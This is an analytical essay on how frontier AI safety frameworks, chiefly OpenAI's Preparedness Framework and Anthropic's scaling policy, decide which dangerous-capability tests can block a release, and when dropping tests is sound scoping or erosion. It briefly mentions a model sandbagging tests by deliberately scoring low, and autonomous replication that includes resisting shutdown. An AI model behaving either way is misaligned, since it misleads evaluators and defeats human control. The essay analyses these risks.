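# Changing which safety evaluations can block an AI release: legitimate scoping and erosion

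## How a safety test can stop an AI model's release

AI developers test their most capable models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. For example, they test whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, or could break into well-defended computer systems on its own. Several developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies that set out which dangers the company tests for and what it must do when a model reaches a set level of ability. Under these policies, some test results can delay or prevent a release, while others only appear in a published report.

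Developers revise these frameworks, and a revision can mean that a test, or a whole category of hazard, can no longer block a release. Some changes are sensible, because tests can stop being useful and early guesses about danger can turn out wrong. Others allow risks that the old rules would have stopped. Telling them apart first requires understanding how a test score can block a release.

The first frameworks date from 2023. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, the testing group ARC Evals (now METR) published an outline for such policies that September, a few days after Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ARC Evals had helped write. Anthropic originally built its policy around levels of safeguards that get stricter as models become more capable. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which sorts dangerous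 capabilities into levels and ties requirements to those levels. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024, with "critical capability levels" at which a model could do severe harm without further precautions.

### From test score to release decision

OpenAI's framework is the easiest to follow in detail because the company applied it to a new model in September 2026 and published the scores. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting the framework, so some of the details may change.

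Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in this version. The framework is concerned with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. In each area, the company sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, which are written descriptions of dangerous levels of ability. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it can meaningfully help a "novice", someone with only a basic technical background, create a known threat. It is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, connected to the right equipment, it can engineer or synthesize a biological threat from start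 to finish without human intervention.

Nobody can directly measure whether a model would enable novices to build a weapon without giving it to them and waiting to see if they do. OpenAI therefore uses automated tests as a substitute. For each test, it sets an indicative threshold in advance, which is a score it will take as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. To find out what a determined attacker could get from the model, OpenAI tests a version that hardly ever refuses on safety grounds, using the strongest settings and supporting software it has. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because somebody may later find a better way to draw out the ability.

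The scores go into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints from across the company for one-year terms. When a score is above the mark, the group can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research such as expert probing or laboratory studies. It is supposed to use "holistic judgment", which includes asking how sound the tests were. The text is fairly clear that the group may clear a model when the scores stay under their marks, but it is vaguer about scores that go over. No rule states how many tests have to point the same way before the group must call a model High.

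If a model is rated High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys the model, and it must meet a set standard of security. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must also halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. For each deployment, staff write a second report on the ways the harm could occur, the measures against each, the evidence that those measures work, and the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group reads this report and recommends deployment, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes others.

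The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". The board of directors can reverse leadership's decision.

### One test, followed through

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model on 3 September, lets readers trace a single test along this path. The test comes from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, and has 322 questions about things going wrong in a virology laboratory. Virologists who had doctorates or were working towards them wrote and reviewed the questions. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and offers four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement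 and no false one.

The threshold for this test is based on human performance. SecureBio tested 36 virology experts, who averaged 22.1%; the expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. OpenAI rounded this to 31%, as an estimate of the 80th percentile, and made it the indicative threshold. A model that scores above 31% has done better on these questions than roughly four in five experts. The threshold is only indicative because the test does not measure whether a novice with that model could grow a virus.

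Astra scored 55.78%. It had refused to answer some of the questions, and when OpenAI counted the refusals as correct answers, to get a cautious upper estimate, the figure rose to 63.11%. OpenAI ran three more tests for the High level in biology, with these results:

| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
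| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Hands-on ("tacit") knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

OpenAI counted Astra as above the threshold on three of the four tests, although it passes the threshold on the hands-on knowledge test only if refusals are included. OpenAI concluded that it should treat Astra as High as a precaution, but said that laboratory studies with real people might still change that.

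That finding meant OpenAI could release the model to the public only with High-standard safeguards against biological misuse and High-standard security in place. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous biology requests. It also ran a fast classifier to detect biological topics in conversations, followed by a second model to block dangerous answers, and it reserved some riskier kinds of help for vetted research organisations. On OpenAI's own test of the most severe biology requests, Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for safe responses, against 0.943 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The safeguarded Astra did less well in SecureBio's outside check, where it refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the predecessor. After the Safety Advisory Group made its recommendation, leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient, and OpenAI released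 the model with a virology score 1.8 times the indicative threshold.

The score probably made little difference in this case. Two other tests supported the same conclusion, and OpenAI had already treated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in biology, so many of the safeguards existed before Astra did. A virology score of 25% might well have changed nothing. Such tests had a larger effect earlier. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI recalls that in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it set out the stronger safeguards, testing and security controls it was preparing. For a later model, a high score mostly keeps those protections in place.

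### Blocking with a condition attached

Under these frameworks, a bad result usually delays a release or makes it conditional on protections, and hardly ever forbids it outright. Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, no test result leads to a permanent ban, and even the halt at Critical lasts only until the company has worked out adequate safeguards. The cybersecurity results for Astra had a more visible effect than the virology score. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity and was pausing internal work on the model wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security controls. It released the model just under four weeks later.

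There is a decent case for this approach. The skill that finds a flaw in software also helps to repair it, and a developer that can keep the dangerous uses in check has little safety reason to withhold the rest. But the decision then depends less on the test and more on a judgement about safeguards, which is much more subjective. Anyone can check whether 55.78 is more than 31, but OpenAI decides whether a set of safeguards "sufficiently minimizes" a risk. AI Lab Watch's critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, rated version 2 as clearer than its predecessor about how tests and safeguards fit together, but complained that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

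The predecessor had a harder edge. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) the company rated each model "low", "medium", "high" or "critical" in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. It was to do so twice, once for the model without protections (the pre-mitigation score) and once with them (the post-mitigation score). The rule was then short:

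- OpenAI could deploy only models with a post-mitigation score of "medium" or below.
- OpenAI could develop further only models with a post-mitigation score of "high" or below.

So a model that still rated "high" in any one area with its protections switched on had to stay inside the company.

This block was also conditional. OpenAI listed restricting a model to trusted users as one possible mitigation. The document ends with two hypothetical cases, one about persuasion and one about cybersecurity, and in both the mitigations lower the rating and the work goes ahead. The rule as written was stricter because OpenAI had to rerun the same dangerous-capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place, and the new rating had to fall below a level set in advance.

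In 2025 OpenAI dropped this re-testing and called it a "flawed approach". The Astra results show one likely reason. The model scored 63.33% on the test of hands-on knowledge, well under the 80% mark, but only because it declined so many questions. It scored 90% when refusals were counted as correct. A low score from a model that refuses is weak evidence about what a patient attacker could still get out of it. The 2023 document did call for re-testing under the "worst known case", which would have helped if OpenAI had done it thoroughly. Under version 2, the company assesses each safeguard separately, for instance by paying people to try to break it. This is a better way to find out whether safeguards work, but the protected model no longer has to stay below any set rating.

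### Blocking, reported and retired tests

OpenAI published dozens of scores in the Astra system card, but most of them could not have delayed the release. The virology test is a blocking evaluation, meaning its result can delay or prevent a release, either directly or by requiring safeguards first. A release's blocking set is all the blocking evaluations that apply to it at a given time. Blocking evaluations can also apply to a company's internal use of a model. Before OpenAI let its own staff use Astra widely as a coding agent, it introduced what it calls "blocking alignment evaluations", which test whether the model behaves as its developers intend.

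A reported evaluation, by contrast, is one that the developer runs and publishes without having to act on the result. HealthBench, which measures how well a model answers questions about health, is an example. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released later the same month, scored 53.2 on it, down from 57.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI disclosed the drop, which had no consequences under the Preparedness Framework, and attributed it largely to shorter answers.

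By the time of the Astra release, OpenAI had retired a set of hacking puzzles and a benchmark called CVE-Bench, the two tests it once used to judge High ability in cybersecurity. Both were saturated, meaning models scored so high on them that the results no longer separated one model from another.

Whether a safety test can block a release depends on whether a rule connects its score to a duty, and readers can't tell that from the score alone. Astra's system card includes two tests that were losing that connection. In one, the model has to identify which of five designed proteins binds to its target. In the other, it designs DNA sequences in competition with a freely available program. OpenAI had used both as interim evidence on whether a model was Critical in biology, with indicative thresholds of 30% and a 90% win rate. For Astra, it published the results one last time, 0.0% and 11.27%,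 alongside the old thresholds, but based its finding on four other tests. If Astra had scored 95% on either test, the card would have reported the score in the same place and the Safety Advisory Group could still have considered it, but the score would no longer have crossed any threshold in force.

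## When narrowing the set of blocking tests is sound and when it is erosion

OpenAI may have had good reasons for removing the thresholds from its protein-binding and DNA-design tests, but it may also have given up some protection.

Narrowing the set of blocking tests is legitimate scoping if the reasons would hold whatever the results were, and if either something else still covers the hazard or good evidence shows that the hazard is minor. For example, a company might drop a test because its answers have leaked onto the internet, while a second test covers the same hazard. The leak is a reason to drop the test whether the newest model scored 10% or 90%.

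Narrowing the set of blocking tests is erosion if it lets through risks that the old set would have stopped and nothing else protects against them equally well, whether or not anyone intended this.

Some changes are neither legitimate scoping nor erosion. If a company drops a test the week after its new model fails it, the change isn't legitimate scoping, because the result prompted it. But if another test happens to catch everything the dropped one caught, the change isn't erosion either, though outsiders would still be right to distrust it.

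Erosion is also different from bad faith, in which a company gives a reason it doesn't believe. A company can believe its reasons but overestimate how well its other tests cover the hazard, and the result is still erosion.

Lowering a pass mark also differs from narrowing the blocking set, because the test stays in the set but becomes easier to pass. For a test of dangerous ability, this means raising the score that counts as alarming, say from 31% to 60%. That can let through as much risk as removing the test, but the argument is about where the threshold belongs, not whether to have one. An honest correction fixes a mistake, such as a wrong answer key or a bug that crashes half the attempts, and leaves a better test with the same power to block. A developer that corrects honestly will fix errors that make its model look safe as readily as errors that make it look dangerous.

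These definitions are hard to apply from outside a company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that some developers had weakened their commitments without clear justification, but noted that some of the original commitments may have been badly calibrated. Without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders struggle to tell adaptation from weakening. A company may also simplify its public text while its internal practice stays the same or gets stricter.

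### The case for fewer blocking tests

The argument for a smaller blocking set starts with false alarms, which become more likely as tests are added. Suppose any single test can stop a release, each test wrongly stops a safe model 5% of the time, and the errors are independent. A safe model then passes all *n* tests with probability 0.95 to the power *n*. The company would wrongly stop 23% of its safe models with five tests and 64% with twenty.

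People also start to ignore alarms that are usually false. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* reports that only 10–20% of clinical alarms need any intervention, and that staff in intensive care, where alarms may sound hundreds of times a day, come to assume that any one alarm is unlikely to matter. In one study covered by *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. The comparison with AI is loose, though, because a release team has far fewer results and can investigate each one. Under a framework like OpenAI's, a false alarm also usually means adding safeguards the model didn't need, and seldom means shelving the model.

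Weak tests also use up expert time. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) examines when a regulator can fairly require a test. It starts from the European Union law requirement that a measure be suitable, necessary and balanced. A suitable test gives enough information about the risk, which a saturated test no longer does. A test is necessary if no less burdensome test is at least as informative, and balanced if its burden doesn't clearly outweigh what it reveals. Burden includes computing power, staff time and disruption to the developer's business.

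One proposal is to start with cheap tests and move to expensive ones only when the cheap ones leave doubt. An example is HonestCyberEval, a hacking test that gives the model the segments of code that contain the flaw. Success is only a weak sign of danger, because real attackers get no such hint. But a model that fails even with the hint is unlikely to manage a real attack, so the evaluators may be able to skip the costlier tests. This approach is probably the best principled basis for legitimate scoping.

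Most of these savings come from not running the test. A company that keeps running a test and publishing the score, but removes the threshold, still pays for the computing and staff and saves only the follow-up work that a bad result would have required. Saving expert time is therefore a good reason to retire a test, but a weak reason to stop it from blocking releases while still reporting its results.

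Companies may also find it harder to remove a requirement than to add one. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) describes this pattern on building sites, where firms added broad rules after accidents and kept obsolete ones out of habit. One safety coordinator described a policy that "does not match what we actually do now". If AI developers behave similarly, a set of blocking tests that never shrinks may contain obsolete tests, so its failure to shrink isn't evidence that the set is healthy.

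The last part of the case is that a rule gives no protection if nobody will follow it. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy, argues this in *responsible scaling policy v3* (2026). Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed certain thresholds would have required safeguards that he thought the company could not build in time without pausing or drastically slowing down. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, although he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. He also warns that people who find a rule unreasonable tend to follow its letter and ignore its spirit, and that complying with it can take safety staff away from more useful work. If he is right, an unworkable rule is worse than no rule because it distorts the assessment of what models can do.

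Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, agree on balance that a company should be honest about its constraints and drop commitments it won't follow. But they point out that the old commitment to pause meant releasing a model without adequate safeguards would do more damage to the company's reputation. A rule can therefore give some protection even if the company might break it.

The obvious weakness of this argument is that the people predicting that nobody will follow the rule would have to follow it themselves. In the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's essay, one critic objected that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky's own account also contains evidence for firm rules. He believes that without something like its old policy, Anthropic would have made its models less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past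 its safeguards). He thinks that goal worked because it was ambitious but achievable. The distinction is reasonable, but he qualifies "achievable" with "at least, it turned out", so the company could not have been sure in advance.

### What a dropped test costs

Suppose a model is dangerous, and two independent tests each miss the danger 20% of the time. Both miss it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so dropping one test raises the miss rate from 4% to 20%. If a hazard has only one test, dropping that test raises the miss rate from 20% to 100%.

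The table puts the two kinds of error side by side, for tests that all cover the same hazard:

| Blocking tests for the hazard | Safe models wrongly stopped | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 4% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 0.16% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 0.032% |

The fifth test wrongly stops about four more safe models in every hundred and catches roughly one more dangerous model in 800, so a company could defend dropping it. Dropping the only test for a serious hazard would be harder to defend.

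The tradeoff also depends on how common dangerous models are. If ten models in a hundred are dangerous, dropping one of two tests spares about four safe models a needless delay and lets through between one and two more dangerous ones. If only one model in a thousand is dangerous, the same change spares about 300 safe models for each extra dangerous one. Those 300 delays are probably not worse than a release that causes the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but they could easily be worse than a release that poses a minor hazard. This is why legitimate scoping allows a company to drop a hazard that it can show to be minor.

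A developer that drops a test may also discover a danger too late to have safeguards ready. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a theoretical model of testing for dangerous capabilities, distinguishes two ways that testing can fail: biased estimates of how dangerous AI systems are, and delays in noticing that they have crossed a threshold.

These figures assume that any one test can stop a release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group weighs the results together, so its error rates could be quite different. For example, if a company stopped a model only when it failed both of two tests, it would wrongly stop 0.25% of safe models but miss 36% of dangerous ones.

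The figures also assume that the tests are independent, which real tests rarely are. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the extreme example of ten layers of protection that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten layers fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so nine of the layers add no protection.

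Most real cases fall in between. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) treats a pair of safety barriers as having a shared cause of failure, with probability *q*<sub>cc</sub>, plus separate failure rates *q*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>2</sub> when that cause is absent. The chance that both fail is then:

*q*<sub>cc</sub> + (1 − *q*<sub>cc</sub>) × *q*<sub>1</sub> × *q*<sub>2</sub>

Suppose two tests each miss a hazard 20% of the time, and a shared cause makes both miss it 10% of the time. When the shared cause is absent, each test misses the hazard about 11% of the time. If those remaining misses are independent of each other, both tests miss the hazard about 11% of the time overall, nearly always because of the shared cause. Two fully independent tests would both miss it 4% of the time.

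Refusals are one plausible reason an AI model might score low on several tests at once. A model that declines dangerous questions, as Astra sometimes did, would score low on every written test that asks them. A model that recognised the tests and deliberately did badly on them would also score low across all of them.

Correlation also reduces false alarms. If twenty tests always made the same mistakes, they would wrongly stop 5% of safe models, rather than the 64% they would stop if their errors were independent. Correlation therefore weakens the case for cutting the number of tests, but a company also loses little by dropping a near-copy of a test it keeps. A test of a different kind, such as a laboratory study with real people alongside a set of written questions, is worth more than you would judge from its error rate alone.

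### Four ways a test loses its force

A developer has four main ways to take away a test's power to block a release without deleting the test. The examples here are invented.

A company can narrow its set of blocking tests by removing a hazard from its safety framework. For example, a developer whose framework covers attacks on water-treatment plants might decide that such attacks are unlikely and take them off the list. Its engineers may keep running the water-plant test, but no score on it can now block a release. The change is sound if the developer has good evidence that the hazard is minor, or if its general hacking tests would catch the same ability. Otherwise it is erosion, because the developer no longer has any test for that hazard that can block a release.

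A developer can also keep a hazard on its list but drop the test for it. Suppose it treats any score above 70% on a chemistry exam as a warning, and drops the exam as saturated after three models in a row score 98%. If it brings in a harder exam, or continues to treat its models as dangerous in chemistry, it has lost very little. If it does neither and later reports that it has no evidence of danger, it is disregarding three results that met its own threshold for a warning.

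A narrow reading of the trigger can stop a test from blocking a release without any change to the test or the written rule. Suppose a framework forbids releasing a model that can carry out a fraud "without human help". In the trial, the model carries out the whole fraud, but a tester has to restart it once after a crash. Staff count the restart as human help, and the company releases the model. The wording allows this, but a criminal could restart the model too, so the danger is the same as if it had never crashed.

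A company can also weaken the consequence of a test result. A developer once had to hold back any model that scored above 50% until outside experts had tried and failed to break its safeguards. Under the new rule, it must publish an explanation within thirty days of release. The test and the threshold are the same, but the result can no longer delay a release. Replacing the outside experts with an equally demanding check would have been legitimate.

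A reader can usually find a deleted hazard or a softened consequence by comparing two versions of a framework. The comparison won't reveal a narrow reading of the framework, because the text hasn't changed. To find that, an outsider needs to know what the test measured and how the company reasoned about the result.

### How erosion happens without anyone choosing it

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger because she thought it was a case of misconduct. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that she expected "amoral, calculating managers" but found an agency that consistently followed its own decision-making procedures. She called the process she found the normalization of deviance. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues,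 2023) summarises it as people gradually coming to accept practices that depart from their own standards, as long as they see no harm. Each newly accepted practice then becomes the starting point for the next departure.

Vaughan's *System Effects* explains how this happens. A group accepts a small irregularity and nothing obviously goes wrong, so the decision becomes a precedent. The people who made the decision become committed to it, and newcomers learn that "this is the way we do it here". Deadlines make it easier to carry on than to stop for a full analysis. Overseers don't step in, because they depend on the project team for information and the team has already concluded that the risk is acceptable. Vaughan calls this last problem "structural secrecy", and it can happen without anyone hiding anything.

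The same thing could happen to a set of blocking tests. A company might have five independent tests for one hazard, each with the error rates in the table, and drop one each year. The first removal raises the miss rate from 0.032% to 0.16%, and a careful reviewer might well approve it. The fourth raises it from 4% to 20%. If reviewers compare each change only with the previous year's rules, every removal looks like the loss of a single test, and nobody compares 20% with the original 0.032%.

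A run of releases without a disaster makes it easier to accept a narrower set of blocking tests, but it is weak evidence of safety. If every release carried a 2% chance of catastrophe, there would still be an 82% chance of getting through ten releases without one.

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI companies are especially exposed to this process, because competition puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to delay a release and because the companies write, run and enforce their own tests. Their evidence is mostly analogy with three past disasters, and they concede that the companies' revisions to safety frameworks would look much the same if the companies were simply learning. The wider research describes the process well but doesn't show how often it ends badly. Most of the 33 works that Sedlar and colleagues reviewed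 were conceptual papers or case studies, and investigators seldom study an organisation that relaxed a rule and came to no harm.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared twelve pairs of successive versions of AI frameworks from seven developers. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The developers also added 173 new commitments, and including these lowers the share to just under half. Where developers published an account of their changes, they failed to clearly identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings.

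These figures show drift in the wording, which isn't the same as erosion, because dropping a saturated test and dropping a hazard's only test would both count as removals. Language models did much of the coding, and no human coded the changes independently of Zhu. Zhu infers nothing about intent, and suggests that the people who write these accounts may simply be more eager to describe what they have added. Even so, an auditor who checks a company against its current text accepts every unannounced change as part of the baseline, much as Vaughan's newcomers did.

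Barkett and colleagues propose a partial way to tell learning from normalization. A company that is learning should revise its rules after it gets new information about safety, while one that is drifting should revise them after its competitors' moves. This is worth checking, but the launch of a powerful rival model can be both a competitor's move and new information about safety.

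## Removing whole hazards from the tests that can block

In April 2025, OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which removed several hazards from the set whose tests can block a release. OpenAI listed the removals in a change log and explained them, which makes them easier to judge than the unannounced changes Zhu counted.

Persuasion was one of the four categories in the 2023 version, so OpenAI could not release a model that still rated "high" on it with safeguards in place. While OpenAI was drafting that version, Aleksander Madry, who led its preparedness work, listed "individualized persuasion" first among four priority areas of catastrophic risk in a statement to US senators.

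In version 2, OpenAI makes a hazard either a Tracked Category or a Research Category, or leaves it out of the framework. The four original categories ended up as follows:

| 2023 category | Part | Status since April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | All of it | Tracked Category |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Biological and chemical | Tracked Category |
| | Nuclear and radiological | Research Category |
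| Persuasion | All of it | Outside the framework |
| Model autonomy | Self-improvement | Tracked Category |
| | Long-range autonomy | Research Category |
| | Autonomous replication and adaptation | Research Category |

Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction. Autonomous replication and adaptation is a model's ability to keep itself running, copy itself, resist shutdown and gather resources.

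Parts of the old persuasion category remain under other headings. In 2023 OpenAI put its tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information) under persuasion. In version 2, deception comes under a new Research Category for models that undermine their safeguards, and social engineering is part of the definition of long-range autonomy. The framework no longer covers the ability to change the beliefs of large numbers of people.

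### What each status requires

Only Tracked Categories have High and Critical thresholds and the safeguard requirements attached to them. For each Tracked Category, OpenAI must also test every model the framework covers before deployment, publish information about the results, and maintain a threat model, which is an account of how the harm could occur.

Self-improvement is a weaker case. The only specific measure OpenAI lists for a High model in that category is tighter security. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI could then sell public access to such a model, as long as the security was in place.

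For a Research Category, OpenAI promises to develop the threat model, work on better tests and share summaries of its findings "where feasible". The Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews and may recommend changes to the framework. OpenAI sets no threshold for these hazards and does not commit to testing for them before a release. AI Lab Watch found it unclear whether or when OpenAI would measure them, and noted that OpenAI's promise to publish results covers only Tracked Categories.

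OpenAI does list a "potential response" for each Research Category, and some of these could affect a release. If a model is High in cybersecurity and is also good at undermining safeguards, OpenAI may require evidence that the safeguards would still work. This adds a requirement for a model that cybersecurity tests have already flagged. For nuclear and radiological threats, the potential response is to heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government, but OpenAI doesn't specify what level of ability would prompt this.

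If OpenAI found that a model could replicate autonomously today, its potential response would be to convert that ability into a Tracked Category, which means starting to write a threshold for it. This is much weaker than the 2023 policy, under which a model that could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal human instruction would have been rated "critical", the level that halted development.

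Persuasion has neither status, so the framework requires no tests, reviews or potential response from OpenAI. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would stop assessing models for persuasion risk before release.

### Five criteria for tracking a hazard

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

- **Plausible:** someone can identify a chain of causes that leads from the capability to severe harm.
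- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.
- **Net new:** the same people could not cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with the tools available in 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

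OpenAI based these partly on a framework from Meta. It has not published a score for each hazard, so the entries in this table are judgements based on its definitions and on what it has said in public:

| Criterion | Persuasion | Nuclear weapons | Autonomous replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes, though the barriers are high | Disputed |
| Measurable | Partly | Not outside classified work | Partly |
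| Severe | Perhaps only at the highest levels | Yes | Unclear |
| Net new | Yes | Yes, for a group that could not build one otherwise | Yes |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Disputed | Yes | Probably |

Nuclear weapons mainly fail the measurability criterion. OpenAI explains that much of the knowledge needed to build a working bomb is classified, so nobody can fully study the danger outside classified settings. It adds that a builder would still need fissile material and specialised equipment, which a chatbot can't supply. OpenAI also continues to train its models to refuse dangerous questions about weapons, and tests whether they do. Mowshowitz, who objects to most of the other changes, accepts this one because he considers biology by far the biggest threat in the group. OpenAI's reasons don't depend on a model's score, and the shortage of fissile material protects people whatever OpenAI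 does, so the change comes close to legitimate scoping.

The case is weaker for radiological weapons, which OpenAI moved at the same time. A bomb that scatters radioactive material needs no fissile material and no secret design, so most of OpenAI's explanation doesn't apply to it. OpenAI calls this risk "related but distinct" and says it will give nuclear research priority because nuclear harm would probably be much more severe. That is a reason to study radiological weapons second. It could also justify calling them a minor hazard, but OpenAI doesn't argue that they are one.

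Autonomous replication is harder to assess because OpenAI defines it narrowly. The model has to survive, spread and commit crimes that add up to severe harm without using any ability that a Tracked Category covers. If it spread by hacking, for instance, the danger would fall under cybersecurity. This definition avoids counting the same danger twice, but it is hard to see how the remaining abilities would cause thousands of deaths. OpenAI says the threat models are not yet mature enough for tracking, which suggests that the risk falls short mainly on plausibility.

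Replication meets the other criteria better. Computer worms copied themselves long before 2021, but none could earn money, rent servers and adapt to the people trying to shut it down. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that a model that managed to replicate and survive would be "very difficult" to control, which sounds close to irremediable. Mowshowitz rejects the claim that the threat is immature, and argues that a company can't protect itself by preparing only for dangers it can describe in detail. He also cites a report from the same week on a new benchmark, RepliBench, as evidence that models were close to replicating on their own. But a benchmark can show that a model can copy itself without showing how this would cause severe harm, so RepliBench is better evidence that the threat is measurable than that it is plausible.

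Persuasion is the strangest of the three, because OpenAI never says which criterion it fails. OpenAI had already described a causal path in 2023, when it wrote that a model rated "high" could "dramatically affect elections and democratic outcomes". It had also explained that the danger was new because strong persuasion had always taken a lot of human effort, and a model could make it nearly free. Since the "net new" criterion takes cost and scale into account, persuasion can meet it despite the long history of propaganda.

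Persuasion less clearly meets the severity criterion. OpenAI measures severity in deaths, grave injuries and dollars, so swinging a national election would not by itself meet the definition, however serious most people would find it. OpenAI seems to have had this criterion in mind when it said that the framework is for risks "meeting a specific definition of severe harms" and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". Its safety researcher Sandhini Agarwal similarly said in Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* that the framework's purpose is "to focus on catastrophic risks". But OpenAI used almost the same definition of catastrophic harm in 2023, when it included persuasion.

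Mowshowitz concluded that the fifth criterion was the only one that could technically exclude persuasion. He has some sympathy for that criterion, since a harm that people can deal with after it starts is less urgent to block in advance. But he objects that persuasion could be impossible to undo in practice, because the people it persuaded would no longer want to undo it.

The criterion that persuasion fails determines what evidence could bring it back. If it fails on severity, somebody would need to show that persuasion could cause far more damage than OpenAI expects. If it fails on reversibility, they would need evidence about whether people can be talked out of what a model has talked them into. OpenAI hasn't said which criterion persuasion fails, so outsiders don't know what finding would change its decision.

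Poor measurement alone can't explain why OpenAI removed persuasion. OpenAI created Research Categories for dangers that don't meet the criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm, and it put nuclear weapons there because it lacked a good test for them. Persuasion would have belonged there too if the only problem were measuring it. Leaving it out of the Research Categories implies that OpenAI either doubts that persuasion could contribute to severe harm or thinks other measures already deal with it.

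The measurability criterion can exclude a danger, however severe the harm would be, because the science of testing for it is immature. A hazard can be real for years before anyone has a good test for it. The criterion also creates a poor incentive, since a developer that spends nothing on measuring a hazard keeps its reason for not tracking it. OpenAI's promise to invest in tests for the Research Categories reduces this problem, but the promise doesn't cover persuasion.

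A practical argument for the criterion is that a threshold no test can inform leaves the decision to guesswork, and a bad test causes false alarms. But a developer with poor tests can still act cautiously. For sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, OpenAI itself suggests using a conservative upper estimate of what the model can do.

### The dispute over persuasion

OpenAI mainly argues that the framework is the wrong tool for managing persuasion risks. It says many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and it points to its work with C2PA, an industry group that sets standards for recording where media came from, and to its support for state bills on the same subject. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the measures that would address these risks instead: the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave; limits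 on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying; and investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations. OpenAI also said it would keep studying how persuasive its models are.

Some people who work on AI safety agreed. One researcher outside OpenAI, speaking anonymously to Goldman and Kahn, thought it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through terms of service. He said the risk is hard to evaluate before release and more amorphous than the risk of a chemical attack. AI Lab Watch, which is generally scathing about OpenAI's trustworthiness, said dropping persuasion "seems right to me", but remained somewhat worried about manipulation and deception. Persuasive ability also has good uses. Goldman and Kahn mention research at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

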